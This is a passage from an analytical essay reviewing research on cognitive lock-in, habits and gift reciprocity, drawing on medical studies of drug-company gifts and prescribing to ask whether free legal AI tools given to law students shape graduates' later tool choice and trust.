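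People who learned a site faster were more likely to buy from it. For example, on a fourth visit to a music site, people with a learning rate of 0.2 had a 2% chance of buying, compared with 1% for people with a rate of 0.1. Johnson and colleagues call the resulting loyalty "cognitive lock-in," in which each visit makes the familiar site easier to use and increases its advantage over sites the customer hasn't learned.

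The shopping data can't fully establish this. A visit may get shorter because the visitor has stopped browsing and come back to buy, in which case the intention to buy explains both the speed and the purchase. Johnson and colleagues discuss this possibility but don't rule it out. They did check whether visits got shorter because web browsers were loading stored copies of pages after the first visit, and most of the learning rates held up.

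An experiment avoids the problem because the researcher decides how much practice each person gets. In *The Role of Skill-Based Habits of Use in Consumer Choice* (Murray, 2004), 245 psychology students looked for articles on a mock news site. Each student used a version with pull-down menus between one and nine times, then used a version with radio buttons once, and chose one of the two for a final search. Other students had rated the two versions about equal beforehand. Among those who used the first version nine times, the average time to reach the article fell from about 135 seconds to 17.

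The more often students had used the first version, the more likely they were to choose it. The change in speed explained this effect, as students tended to stay with the first version if they were slower on the second than on their last attempt with the first. Those who had clicked down a wrong path while learning were much less likely to stay, so a tool that frustrates beginners may not keep them, even if it stays free for a long time.

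Students' ratings of how much they liked and trusted their chosen version, and how risky it seemed, did not predict which version they chose. Murray takes this as a sign that lock-in doesn't depend on trust, but accepts that the ratings can't settle the question. They are a weak test because each student rated the version they had just picked. Those who stayed and those who left were both rating a favourite, so their scores would likely be similar.

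Most students said they would have picked the same version even with no experience of either. They seem to have thought they chose it for its design, although Murray had changed their choices by varying how much they practised. A lawyer who says that Westlaw is simply better may be making the same mistake, which is a reason to be careful with surveys of which service lawyers prefer and why.

In *Explaining Cognitive Lock-In*, Murray and Häubl (2007) developed a theory of "skill-based habits of use". In their account, a person's choice between a familiar product and a new one depends on how much experience they have with the familiar one, whether they made errors while learning it, and their goal when choosing. A student who wants to finish an assignment quickly would probably return to the familiar tool, but one who wants to explore alternatives might not.

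Later work by the same two researchers is evidence against the idea that people become loyal to a product when they have no alternative. *Freedom of Choice, Ease of Use, and the Formation of Interface Preferences* (Murray and Häubl, 2011) compared people who could choose among interfaces while learning with people who could not. The experiment strongly supported the theory of psychological reactance, which holds that people turn against something when they feel it has been forced on them. Under the rival skill theory, having no choice should help the dominant product, since users learn nothing else. If reactance applies to legal AI tools, a law school that gives its students only Harvey might produce more graduates who want to try Legora than one that offers both.

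If skill explains why lawyers prefer the service they trained on, that preference should weaken quickly once they use another one regularly. In the table, the new service's disadvantage falls to half a minute by the 100th search, which a junior lawyer doing five searches a day would reach in a month. If lawyers whose firm has only Lexis still want Westlaw after a year, lack of skill with Lexis can't be the reason.

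Skill also fades without practice. In the shopping data, visits took longer when more time had passed since the last one. Six months of free access after graduation could help a vendor by keeping graduates in practice until they start work. A redesign could hurt the vendor by making that practice less useful. Johnson and colleagues advise companies with an easily learned website to leave its layout alone, because customers who have to learn a new one "might decide to learn someone else's instead". By that reasoning, Thomson Reuters took a risk when it made a new version of Westlaw compulsory.

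It is less clear how much of this applies to AI. A general version of the power law counts earlier experience as extra attempts. If 100 searches on the old service count as 20 on the new one, the first search on the new one takes 5.6 minutes instead of 10. Experience should transfer well between tools that accept questions in ordinary English, since a student who can ask Protégé a clear question can ask CoCounsel the same one. Saved prompts, document folders and drafting templates transfer less easily. The free chatbot part of an AI product may therefore create less lock-in than the old databases, which had their own search commands and menus.

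### Habits and familiar surroundings

Using a tool out of habit is different from knowing how to use it. Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*, describe interface habits as fast, automatic responses to stable cues on a screen. In their laboratory study, people selected an option markedly faster and more accurately after 80 repetitions. Because the cue largely triggers the response, a person may click where a button used to be even after reading that it has moved.

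People can also slip back into old habits when they intend to use something new. *Habit slips*, a study of consumers who had bought new products and meant to use them, found that old habits explained a quarter of the cases in which a product was never used. Consumers were more likely to use a new product when they fitted it into something they already did. Lexis and Westlaw have an advantage over Harvey here because their AI is inside accounts that students already use, whereas students have to remember to open Harvey.

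For a law student, the cues might include the library computer, the law school's login page and a bookmark in the browser. A new associate at a firm loses many of these cues and gets a different computer, a firm portal and perhaps a billing code to enter before each search. If the habit depends on the old cues, changing workplaces should weaken it, even though the associate still knows how to use the old tool. If early use lasted because of skill alone, the move should have little effect, because skill carries over to the new job and fades only with disuse.

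Some cues also stay the same when people move to a new workplace. If a law firm subscribes to the service an associate used in training, the associate sees the same search box every morning. A doctor with OpenEvidence on her phone still sees the app when she moves to another hospital.

Researchers could test this in medicine by comparing new doctors who stay at the hospital where they trained with those who move. OpenEvidence is a good tool to study because it is free at both hospitals, so the employer's budget matters less. If doctors who move use it much less than those who stay, the habit depended partly on the place, while equal use would mean that surroundings aren't very important. The comparison would need care because doctors who stay may differ from those who leave, and colleagues at the new hospital may recommend a different tool.

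### Gifts and obligation

A free account can matter because it leads to use, but also because the recipient may want to repay the gift. Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), in *You Owe Me*, tested this second effect in a laboratory. The gift gave recipients no information about quality and no financial reason to return the favour, which ruled out two ordinary reasons for favouring a generous company.

According to the American Economic Association, 740 people took part in an experiment on gifts. Recipients had to make a decision that could favour the giver, sometimes at a third party's expense. The researchers compared recipients' decisions when they got a gift and when the giver withheld one, and varied the size of the gift and whether others knew about it.

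Malmendier and Schmidt found that small gifts strongly influenced decisions in the giver's favour, especially when a third party bore the cost. Recipients knew well why they had received the gift. Schmidt explains in *Why Do Decision Makers Reciprocate to Gifts?* that making the gift larger or disclosing it changed little. Withholding a gift provoked a strong reaction against the person who could have given it.

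A junior lawyer's situation resembles the condition with the strongest effect. As a student, the lawyer received lunch and gift cards, and now a firm or its client pays for the searches. Schena's $140 in gift cards is trivial next to the cost of a law degree, but if the size of a gift matters little, as the experiment suggests, a vendor doesn't need to spend more. Since people resent a giver who holds back, a company may have to keep giving once students expect gifts.

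However, there are good reasons to doubt that the effect would last into practice. The participants repaid their gifts within an experiment, while a law student would be repaying a lunch several years later, and to a company rather than a person. Students also receive gifts from competitors, and a student who attends a lunch hosted jointly by Lexis and Westlaw would presumably feel equally obliged to both.

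To separate obligation from habit, a researcher would need to compare students with the same free access, only some of whom received rewards. If both groups used the tool equally in training and chose it equally often at work, obligation would explain little of their later use. Medical researchers have run experiments closer to professional life, using items that carry a drug's brand name.

### Lasting preferences among shoppers

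The best evidence that early experience can shape choices for decades comes from grocery purchases. Market shares of the same brands differ widely between American regions, and people who move keep some of their old preferences. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010) combined records of what households bought with information about where they had lived. People who grew up in a place see the same prices, products and advertising as neighbours who moved there from a region where a different brand dominates. A systematic difference in what the two groups buy therefore points to their earlier experience.

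Bronnenberg and colleagues found that preferences formed through past experiences were highly persistent and explained 40% of the geographic variation in market shares. Even experiences from 50 years earlier had an effect. They also calculated that such preferences could give established companies a durable advantage and make it hard for new ones to enter the market.

A change of surroundings did not erase the movers' preferences, which supports the idea that a preference can outlast the circumstances that created it. Their kitchen routines and the packaging may have moved with them, though. Murray points out that skill can't explain why somebody prefers Coke to Pepsi, because both take the same skill to open and drink. The same is true of most packaged goods, so the trouble of learning a new interface wasn't what kept the movers loyal. In their slides for a talk on the study, Bronnenberg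 and colleagues list habit, learning about products, advertising and the influence of other people as possible sources of brand preference.

Grocery shoppers choose for themselves, spend a few dollars and are rarely experts, so lawyers, doctors and engineers may behave differently. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, by Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, examines products whose national-brand and store-brand versions are physically the same. For headache remedies, pharmacists chose the national brand 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer. For staples such as salt and sugar, chefs spent a share on national brands that was 12 percentage points lower than that of similar people who weren't chefs. A store-brand version may cost a third as much, according to NBER's *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014), and the study attributes much of the willingness to pay more to shoppers'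 lack of knowledge.

Professional training can weaken brand loyalty, at least when it teaches the relevant fact. A pharmacist knows that two tablets contain the same dose of the same drug, and the label confirms it. A lawyer comparing two AI tools has no such label, and even tools built on the same model may search different documents and check citations differently. The lawyer can't tell from knowing contract law which tool invents fewer cases. To find out, the lawyer would need test results for both tools on the kind of question at hand.

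The two grocery studies are compatible. One finds that past experience affects which brand people buy, and the other that informed people pay less for a brand name when the contents are identical. Neither followed students into a profession to see whether expertise removed an earlier preference. Pharmacists might also have been careful shoppers before they studied pharmacy.

### Staying with a tool without overrating it

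A lawyer can know exactly how often her tool is wrong and still keep using it. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a rival answers 85, and she knows both figures. She checks every answer, and each mistake takes her 20 minutes to correct. Over the next 100 questions, the rival would save her 100 minutes of corrections, but learning it would take her about two hours, based on the figures in the practice table, so it makes sense to stay. Over 200 questions, switching would save her time overall. If she still stayed, she would be short-sighted or set in her ways, but she would not be misjudging either tool's accuracy. She could also stay out of habit or gratitude without misjudging it. Graduates' continued use of a tool is therefore weak evidence of how accurate they believe it is.

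Habit could lead graduates to over-rely on AI even if they have no false beliefs about its accuracy. A student who has spent three years copying the AI's summary into assignments without opening the case may do the same at work, even though she knows that summaries are sometimes wrong. The habit of not checking could also survive a change of tool, such as a move from Lexis to Harvey.

Some evidence hints at how early use could also lead to false beliefs about a tool. Farrell and Klemperer cite research from the 1950s in which people came to like a product better after they had chosen or received it, to feel consistent. The students in Murray's experiment seem to have credited the design's merits for a preference that came from practice. But people can like a product more, or find it easier to use, without believing that its answers are correct. Whether users of an AI tool come to overestimate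 its accuracy depends largely on which of its mistakes they notice.

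## Gifts to medical trainees and their later prescribing

Drug companies gave medical students pens, lunches and textbooks long before AI companies gave them software. In a survey that Sierles and colleagues published in 2005, American students received a gift or attended a company-sponsored event about once a week on average. Some schools restricted these gifts years before others did, so researchers can compare what the schools' graduates later prescribed to test whether an influence during training lasts.

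Researchers have also run experiments with trainees. These are easier to interpret than comparisons between schools, but they cover minutes rather than years.

### A logo on a clipboard

Grande, Frosch and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of Exposure to Small Pharmaceutical Promotional Items on Treatment Preferences*, tested whether a drug's logo alone could change what medical students thought of the drug. They recruited 352 third- and fourth-year students, 198 at the University of Miami and 154 at the University of Pennsylvania, and told them the study was about clinical decision-making. On some days, students signed in on a clipboard with the logo of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, and received their study number on Lipitor notepaper. On other days, the clipboard and paper were plain. The students didn't know the logos were part of the experiment.

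The students then took an Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort words and pictures as fast as they can. In one round, Lipitor shares a key with pleasant words, and Zocor, a rival drug, shares the other with unpleasant words. A later round swaps the drugs. If a student is faster when Lipitor shares a key with pleasant words, the researchers infer a preference for Lipitor that the student may not be aware of. A score of zero means no preference. Doctors considered Zocor nearly as effective as Lipitor, and its active ingredient was available as a generic, so there was little medical reason to prefer Lipitor.

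| Students | Score with plain items | Score with Lipitor items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, fourth year | 0.47 | 0.66 | +0.19 |
| Miami, third year | 0.53 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| Pennsylvania, fourth year | 0.52 | 0.22 | −0.30 |
| Pennsylvania, third year | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.02 |

The logos made fourth-year students at Miami like Lipitor more (P = .05) and fourth-year students at Pennsylvania like it less (P = .002). They had no significant effect on third-year students at either school. Miami allowed drug companies to give students gifts and meals, while Pennsylvania prohibited most of them. Grande and colleagues had expected Pennsylvania's policy to weaken the effect of the logos, but the effect reversed. They suggest that students had learned about marketing tactics from the policy, so the logos put them on guard. In a follow-up survey, 63% of the Pennsylvania students who answered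 agreed that gifts or food from sales representatives would make them more likely to prescribe a company's products, compared with 29% at Miami.

The reversal is less solid than it looks. For all 352 students together, the logos made no significant difference (0.50 without them and 0.45 with them), so the result depends on splitting the students by school and year. Only 59 fourth-years across both schools saw the logos, because the researchers assigned the logos by day and fourth-years tended to come on days without them. The two schools also differ in more than their gift policies. When the researchers asked students directly which drug they preferred, the logos had no effect at either school.

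The students got only a sheet of notepaper, so they had nothing to repay. If the effect at Miami is real, it came from seeing the brand, not from the sense of obligation that Malmendier and Schmidt measured. The Miami result also shows how a school could change how its students react to a vendor without controlling what the vendor does.

### How residents justify gifts

Many medical students think they have earned what drug companies give them. In the 2005 survey, 80% agreed that accepting gifts and lunches is sometimes fine because most students have large debts and little income. In *Because I'm Worth It* (2010), Sah and Loewenstein tested whether thinking about hardship makes gifts seem more acceptable.

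In one experiment, 301 residents in pediatrics and family medicine took one of three versions of an online survey, chosen at random. The control version asked how acceptable various company gifts were before asking any other relevant questions. The second version began with questions about working hours, sleep, salary and debt. The third asked the same questions, then asked whether stagnant salaries and rising debt justify accepting gifts. About 22% of residents in the control group found gifts acceptable, compared with 48% of those reminded of their sacrifices and 60% of those also asked whether hardship justified accepting gifts.

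The survey compared separate groups of residents, although Lexchin (2026), in *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, describes it as though the same residents had changed their minds during it. Separate groups provide better evidence, because people who answer the same question twice may guess what the researcher wants.

Most residents rejected the excuse when asked directly, but reading it still affected them. On a five-point scale, the version with the excuse raised ratings of how acceptable gifts were by about half a point more among residents who rejected it than among those who didn't. Residents who accepted the excuse were already comfortable with gifts in every group, so their ratings had less room to rise.

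Sah and Loewenstein also made some residents feel poorer by changing the salary options in the survey. Most residents earned around $42,000. In some surveys the lowest option was "$0–$100k", so every resident had to tick one of the bottom boxes, while in others the options ran from under $20,000 to over $50,000. The researchers varied the options for hours of sleep in a similar way. Half of the residents who saw the discouraging options rated their working conditions as okay or worse, compared with 37% of the others.

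The survey measured what residents considered acceptable a few minutes later. It involved no actual gifts and no prescribing data. Still, it helps explain why a tired law student with large debts might take gift cards from LexisNexis without worrying about the company's motives. A student who feels entitled to the gift cards may also feel less need to return the favor, which would weaken the obligation that gifts are supposed to create. Neither Sah and Loewenstein nor Malmendier and Schmidt tested entitlement and obligation together.

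### Prescriptions by graduates of schools that restricted gifts

The main evidence about working doctors comes from King, Essick and colleagues' *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing* (2013). They identified 14 American medical schools that by 2004 had a gift restriction policy, which bans or limits gifts from drug and device companies. They couldn't include later policies because graduates spend several years in residency before they prescribe independently, and the prescription records ran from July 2008 to March 2009. Many of the 14 schools introduced their policies because of state laws or military rules. Some schools banned nearly all gifts, and others had only vague restrictions.

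The researchers compared doctors who graduated from these schools in 2003 or 2004, when the policy was in force, with doctors who graduated two years before their school's policy began. They looked at three recently launched psychiatric drugs, each a reformulation of a product already on the market: lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse), a stimulant; paliperidone (Invega), an antipsychotic; and desvenlafaxine (Pristiq), an antidepressant. For each drug, they measured how often doctors chose it over older drugs in the same class.

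Lisdexamfetamine made up 7.4% of stimulant prescriptions from doctors who graduated before the policy and 5.9% from those who graduated after it began. The policy could explain the difference, but newer doctors might prescribe differently from older ones for other reasons.

King and colleagues therefore added a comparison group from 20 schools that restricted gifts only in 2008, after all the doctors in the study had left. They matched the doctors from these schools to the others by graduation year, specialty and number of prescriptions. In the comparison group, lisdexamfetamine's share rose 0.8 percentage points, from 8.3% among the earlier graduates to 9.1% among the later ones.

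Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with the policy:

(5.9 − 7.4) − (9.1 − 8.3) = −1.5 − 0.8 = −2.3 percentage points

If the policy schools had followed the same trend as the others, their later graduates' share would have been 8.2%. The actual share was 5.9%, about 28% lower. For paliperidone, the share fell from 1.7% to 0.5% at the policy schools and rose from 1.2% to 1.4% at the others, a difference of −1.4 percentage points between the two changes.

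This method works only if graduates' prescribing would have changed by the same amount in both groups of schools without the policy, though the groups can differ in other ways. Data on several earlier classes could show whether prescribing had been changing at the same rate in both groups, but King and colleagues had only one earlier and one later cohort for each.

Their main results are odds ratios, also adjusted for the doctor's specialty, sex and number of prescriptions, how the patient paid, and fixed differences between schools. An odds ratio of 0.5 would mean that the policy halved the odds of a prescription being for the new drug. The table gives the estimates with their 95% confidence intervals.

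| New drug | All 14 policy schools | Nine schools with a policy by 2002 | 11 schools with clear monetary limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisdexamfetamine | 0.44 (0.22–0.88) | 0.21 (0.09–0.51) | 0.40 (0.18–0.88) |
| Paliperidone | 0.25 (0.07–0.85) | 0.20 (0.04–0.96) | 0.21 (0.06–0.72) |
| Desvenlafaxine | 1.54 (0.79–3.03) | 0.82 (0.35–1.92) | 1.00 (0.47–2.12) |

Graduates who trained under a policy were significantly less likely to prescribe two of the three new drugs. The estimate for desvenlafaxine is in the opposite direction, but its interval includes no effect. King and colleagues attribute the desvenlafaxine results largely to the earlier graduates in the comparison group, who prescribed a relatively large amount of it. The results for the other two drugs also depend on how much the comparison group prescribed.

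Students at the nine schools with a policy by 2002 spent at least half of medical school under it. Their odds ratio for lisdexamfetamine was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for all 14 schools, which is consistent with longer exposure having a larger effect. The evidence that stricter policies work better is much weaker. The odds ratio for lisdexamfetamine was 0.40 at the 11 schools with stricter policies, only slightly below the 0.44 for all 14 schools, which include those 11.

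The size of the effect is uncertain even for the two drugs with significant results. The raw shares for lisdexamfetamine give an odds ratio of about 0.71, so much of the reported effect comes from the statistical adjustments. For paliperidone, the raw and adjusted odds ratios are both about 0.25, but only 102 of the 1,172 doctors in the antipsychotic analysis prescribed it.

The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. The model accounts for similarities among prescriptions by the same doctor but not among doctors from the same school, although each policy applied to a whole school and there were only 14 schools. A strict correction for testing three drugs would leave both main results just short of statistical significance.

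King and colleagues point out that some schools may have taught students about drug marketing when they introduced their policies, and the study can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the rules. The study also didn't include the rules at the hospitals where graduates did their residencies. Lexchin describes laws in Vermont, Massachusetts and Minnesota that ban most gifts to physicians. If such a law prompted a school's policy, it could also have kept gifts away from graduates who stayed to practise in the state. The comparison with earlier graduates removes this effect only if the same proportion of both cohorts stayed.

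Lexchin reports that King and Bearman found, in 189 million psychiatric drug prescriptions from 2005 to 2009, that new drugs' market shares were between 39% and 83% lower in states with gift bans. This suggests that gifts to doctors already in practice affect what they prescribe, regardless of their experience at medical school.

The launch dates make King and colleagues' result harder to explain as brand loyalty. Paliperidone, the oldest of the three drugs, went on sale in December 2006, at least two years after the last of these students had graduated, so no company could have given them pens or lunches promoting these drugs at medical school. If the policies caused the difference, they must have had a more general effect, perhaps by making students more skeptical of sales representatives or less interested in new branded drugs.

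### Rules during residency

Residents prescribe drugs every day, so rules during residency might affect their habits more directly. Epstein, Busch and colleagues (2013), in *Does exposure to conflict of interest policies in psychiatry residency*, compared 1,652 psychiatrists from 162 residency programs. About half had finished in 2001, before the programs adopted policies on dealing with drug companies, and half in 2008. The researchers sorted the programs by how restrictive their 2008 policies were and looked at the antidepressants the psychiatrists prescribed in 2009.

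Psychiatrists who finished training in 2008 prescribed heavily promoted antidepressants less often than those who finished in 2001, whatever their program's policy. The gap was 4.3 percentage points larger in the most restrictive programs than in the least restrictive (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 7.0), and 3.6 points larger than in the moderately restrictive ones. For new versions of older branded drugs, such as controlled-release tablets, the gap was 3.0 points larger in the most restrictive programs than in the least.

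*Effects of Conflict-of-Interest Policies in Psychiatry Residency on Antidepressant Prescribing* (Epstein, Asch and Barry, 2013), a summary of the study, adds that the 2001 graduates' prescribing did not differ significantly between the three groups of programs. This makes it less likely that the strictest programs had always produced doctors who avoided promoted drugs. It doesn't rule out other changes at those programs between 2001 and 2008, such as new teachers or more emphasis on evidence.

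The two drugs classed as heavily promoted, Lexapro and Cymbalta, were on sale while the 2008 graduates were in training. Unlike King and colleagues' students, these residents could therefore have become used to prescribing them. But the study can't show whether the effect lasted beyond 2009, their first year in practice.

In 1992, the internal medicine residency at McMaster University in Ontario restricted residents' contact with drug company representatives. The University of Toronto had no such policy. Some years later, McCormick and colleagues (2001) surveyed 25 doctors who had trained at McMaster under the policy, 17 who had trained there before it and 157 who had trained at Toronto.

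Doctors who had trained under the policy were less likely than those from Toronto to consider information from representatives beneficial (odds ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.94). The difference was about as large when they were compared with doctors who had trained at McMaster before the policy (odds ratio 0.39), but the groups were so small that this difference could have been due to chance. The comparison within McMaster is more informative, because doctors at the two universities may have differed for reasons unrelated to the policy.

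About 88% of all three groups had met representatives in their offices, so the policy doesn't seem to have kept doctors away from them. An earlier survey by Ferguson and colleagues also found that internists from residency programs with restrictive policies were no less likely to see representatives or accept samples. Doctors may therefore keep seeing representatives while putting less weight on what they hear. Lexchin notes that McCormick and colleagues did not measure prescriptions, so it is unknown whether McMaster's policy affected them.

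Of these studies, McCormick and colleagues' is the closest to the question of trust in an AI tool, because doctors can believe a sales representative too readily, just as they can an AI tool. However, McCormick and colleagues only asked doctors whether they found the representatives' information beneficial, and didn't test whether the doctors could tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

### A survey that found no lasting difference

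The evidence against a lasting effect comes mainly from *Medical Schools’ Industry Interaction Policies Not Associated With Trainees’ Self-Reported Behavior* (2015), by Yeh, Austad and colleagues. In 2011, they surveyed third-year residents from 120 American medical schools and received 739 replies, a response rate of 44%. They could rate the policies of 82 of the schools, which left 426 residents in the analysis.

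Residents from schools with strict policies were as likely as the others to accept gifts and meals, talk to representatives about drugs and attend sponsored lectures. The researchers also asked residents what they would prescribe for four common problems (diabetes, high cholesterol, high blood pressure and insomnia). The strictness of their medical school's policies made no significant difference to how often residents chose a branded drug or gave an evidence-based answer.

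Yeh and colleagues conclude that any protection from medical school policies didn't last, and suggest that the residency matters more. They offer two explanations. Residents who work long hours may feel more justified in accepting gifts, which is close to what Sah and Loewenstein found, and residents may also copy the senior doctors around them. The survey couldn't test the second explanation because the researchers had no ratings of policies at the residents' hospitals.

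The survey may have been too small, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that it might have missed small differences. Its measures of policy strength were also rough. They came from ratings by two organizations, the American Medical Student Association and the Institute on Medicine as a Profession. Yeh, Austad and colleagues (2014) compared the two organizations' 2010 ratings in an earlier survey of students, *Association of Medical Students' Reports of Interactions*, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between their scores for gift policies. When ratings differ this much on which schools are strict about gifts, a real effect of strictness is hard to detect. Epstein and colleagues drew on the same two organizations for their ratings of residency programs, but still found a difference.

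The student survey also raises doubts about how much the policies reduced gifts to students while they were still at school. On one rating of policy strictness, the odds that a student had received a gift in the past six months were 62% lower at a school with the strictest possible policy than at one with the weakest. After the researchers adjusted for each school's federal research funding, the difference shrank to 22% and was no longer statistically significant. Research-heavy schools may have had stricter policies, but their students may have received fewer gifts for some other reason. If a policy barely affects the gifts students receive, there is no reason to expect it to affect their prescribing several years later.

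King and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing graduates of the same school, which removes the effect of permanent differences between schools, such as heavy research funding. They also used pharmacy records of what doctors prescribed, while Yeh and colleagues relied on residents' own accounts but covered many more schools.

Both findings could be right. In the surveys by Yeh and colleagues and McCormick and colleagues, trainees from stricter places still met representatives, but a doctor can attend a sponsored lunch and ignore the sales pitch. That doesn't explain why residents from strict schools were no less likely to choose branded drugs in Yeh and colleagues' four scenarios. Lexchin writes of school and residency policies "shown to have long-term effectiveness". That claim is too strong for evidence consisting of one study whose results varied by drug, another that covered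 the first year of practice, and a survey that found no effect.

### How long habits from residency last

Researchers have stronger evidence that where doctors train affects how they practise. According to the American Medical Association's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns*, Chen and colleagues (2014) studied 2,851 primary care physicians who treated 491,948 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people. They compared doctors who had trained in regions with high medical spending with those who had trained in regions with low spending.

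Among doctors practising in high-spending regions, those who had also trained in one spent an average of $1,926 more per patient each year than those who had trained in low-spending regions, according to AJMC's *Residency Has Lasting Effect on Spending Habits of Doctors*. The Hospitalist (2015) reports that the difference had disappeared among doctors with 16 years of practice and that the study doesn't establish causality. Doctors who like to order many tests might choose to train where others do the same.

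Habits from training may wear off slowly, which would explain why the difference disappeared after 16 years. But doctors who had practised that long had also trained earlier, when high-spending and low-spending regions may have differed less. Researchers would have to follow the same doctors through their careers to separate the two explanations.

Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, followed 2,714 internists who qualified in 2002 and moved to a new region after residency. They measured how well each could recognize when a patient needed less treatment. Doctors who moved to regions with heavier use of medical services were worse at this a decade later than at the end of residency.

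Their training had mattered at the start. Doctors who trained in places with less intensive care were consistently better at sparing patients unnecessary treatment, according to the Geisel School of Medicine's *Residency Training Predicts Physicians' Ability to Practice Conservatively* (2014). Weng and colleagues' results suggest that a new workplace can gradually undo some of that advantage. The theory of habits and familiar surroundings would predict roughly this, but a doctor in a busy hospital may also give more treatment because colleagues and patients expect it.

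These studies are relevant to the AI claim in a way the gift studies are not, because residents learn a style of practice by repeating it daily for years, much as law students learn to use a research service. They suggest that a habit from training could last well into a career before the workplace eventually changes it. If the same holds for lawyers, an associate's first years at a firm would be a better time to change how they check AI answers than law school, where the firm has no say, or mid-career, when many of their habits have already changed.

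### From drugs to AI tools

A medical student who accepts a drug company's lunch gets no practice prescribing the drug and forms no habit of it, whereas a law student with a free account may use the tool for three years. If lunches and pens can affect prescribing years later, free access could plausibly have a larger effect on which tool a lawyer prefers. Its effect on trust is harder to predict because regular users, unlike students who accept a lunch, see some of the product's mistakes and so learn something about how well it works.

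Free drug samples are a better match for free software. A resident who gives patients samples gets used to choosing that drug, and an insurer or patient pays for later prescriptions, much as a law firm pays for a graduate's searches. Epstein and colleagues rated residency programs on ten aspects of policy, including samples, gifts, meals and visits from representatives, so their results can't show how much of the difference came from samples.

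The doctors in King and colleagues' study were choosing drugs that hadn't existed when they were students. The equivalent in law would be a graduate who, after three years of points and pizza from LexisNexis, is quicker to try new products from any legal AI company, rather than one who stays loyal to Lexis. Competitors such as Harvey or Legora might therefore gain customers from rewards that LexisNexis paid for.

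Doctors also have more freedom than junior lawyers to act on a preference. They usually choose a drug for each patient, within limits set by insurers and hospitals, while junior lawyers mostly use what their firm has bought. An influence strong enough to noticeably change prescriptions might therefore have no noticeable effect on which research service lawyers use, but it could still affect how carefully they check the answers.

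None of the prescribing studies tests the fourth link, that professionals come to trust a tool more than its accuracy warrants. Prescribing lisdexamfetamine instead of an older stimulant isn't necessarily a mistake, and King and colleagues warn that restricting gifts could slow the spread of a better drug. Prescription records also don't show what a doctor believed or checked.

OpenEvidence, a free clinical AI tool funded by advertisers, directly combines drug marketing with AI. The American Medical Association's *Exposure to pharma reps affects trainees' Rx knowledge* quotes researchers who had a similar worry about an earlier technology, that even reputable phone apps "can present industry bias through paid advertisements". A drug company's advertisement next to a clinical answer is similar to the Lipitor logo on the clipboard, except that a doctor sees the advertisement while deciding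 on treatment.

Researchers could measure the effect by giving residents the same patient case and the same AI answer, showing half of them a drug company's advertisement beside the answer, and comparing what they prescribe. If some of the answers wrongly favored the advertised drug, the experiment would also show whether the advertisement made residents less likely to notice the error. Repeating the experiment at hospitals with strict and lenient gift rules would test whether Pennsylvania's reversal was due to chance.

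Difference-in-differences could also be useful in law, because schools joined Harvey's program at different times. Researchers could give graduates legal questions and an AI tool that is sometimes wrong, then measure what share of its wrong answers they accept. They could compare how that share changed at schools that joined in 2025 and at schools that still hadn't joined. Suppose it rose from 30% to 38% at the early schools after Harvey arrived, and from 31% to 36% at the others. Researchers who looked only at the early schools would attribute all 8 percentage points to Harvey, but 5 of them would reflect a change that happened everywhere, so only 3 could be due to Harvey. Those 3 points would measure the effect of adding one more AI tool, since students at both groups of schools already had free AI from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

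## Whether professionals keep the tools they trained on

In *Physician Perspectives on Pharmaceutical Promotion*, Mooney, Austad and colleagues (2025) compared doctors' attitudes to drug companies during training with the same doctors' attitudes in practice, which is a direct way to test for a lasting preference. In 2011, their group surveyed 2,349 American medical students and residents, including the residents in Yeh and colleagues' study. In 2024, they contacted 901 of them again and matched 291 replies to the earlier answers. The respondents were by then about 41 on average, and 80% spent at least half their time caring for patients.

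For 289 of them, the researchers knew whether they had received industry gifts in both years.

| | Gift in 2024 | No gift in 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift in 2011 | 73 | 55 | 128 |
| No gift in 2011 | 63 | 98 | 161 |

Of the 128 doctors who took gifts as trainees, 73 (57%) also took them in 2024, compared with 63 (39%) of the 161 who had not. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be from 6 to 29 percentage points. Many doctors also changed their behavior, as 63 of the 136 who took gifts in 2024 had reported none in 2011.

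The early gifts may not have caused the later ones. Suppose that 100 of 200 doctors are relaxed about gifts and have a 70% chance of taking one in any year, while the other 100 are wary and have a 25% chance. Suppose also that earlier gifts don't affect later choices. In the first year, 95 doctors take a gift, and about 58% of them take one again 13 years later. Of the 105 who took none, about 38% take one later. This gap is almost the same as the one among the real doctors, but it comes entirely from differences in temperament. Differences in where the doctors trained, or in how actively companies market to their specialty, could also produce it.

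Only a third of the people contacted replied, and the sample contained too many academic researchers. Respondents may also have played down their dealings with companies.

The share who thought doctors could get useful information from marketing rose from 66.3% to 76.9%. Only 47% had received a gift in 2024, so many of those who found marketing informative had received none. But the share who strongly agreed that marketing threatens trust in medicine also rose, from 5.6% to 14.5%, and the share who wanted medical schools to keep companies away from students in training facilities rose from 59.6% to 72.2%. Mooney and colleagues can't tell whether these changes came from leaving training or from changes in medicine generally. A 2024 survey of trainees would help. If they also found marketing more informative than trainees did in 2011, experience in practice would be a less likely explanation.

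Like McCormick and colleagues' survey, this one measured doctors' opinions of the information and not its accuracy, so it can't show misplaced trust.

### Surgeons and the implants they know

Surgical implants are more like professional software than gifts are, because surgeons need practice to use them well. In a hip replacement, the surgeon can cement both parts of the implant to the bone, cement neither, or cement only the stem. Palmer, Baji and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 senior surgeons about this choice in *What influences UK-practising consultant hip surgeons’ decision-making about implant fixation?* Many had trained in a hospital or region with its own tradition, and had become skilled in two of the three methods. They got good results with the methods they knew, which gave them a reason to keep using them.

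This is close to the theory of skill-based habits, but it doesn't mean that the surgeons were wrong. They had not agreed on which method was best for younger patients without complications, and a surgeon may well get better results with a familiar method than with one that is slightly better on average. More worryingly, surgeons with different preferences sometimes cited the same research to support their choices.

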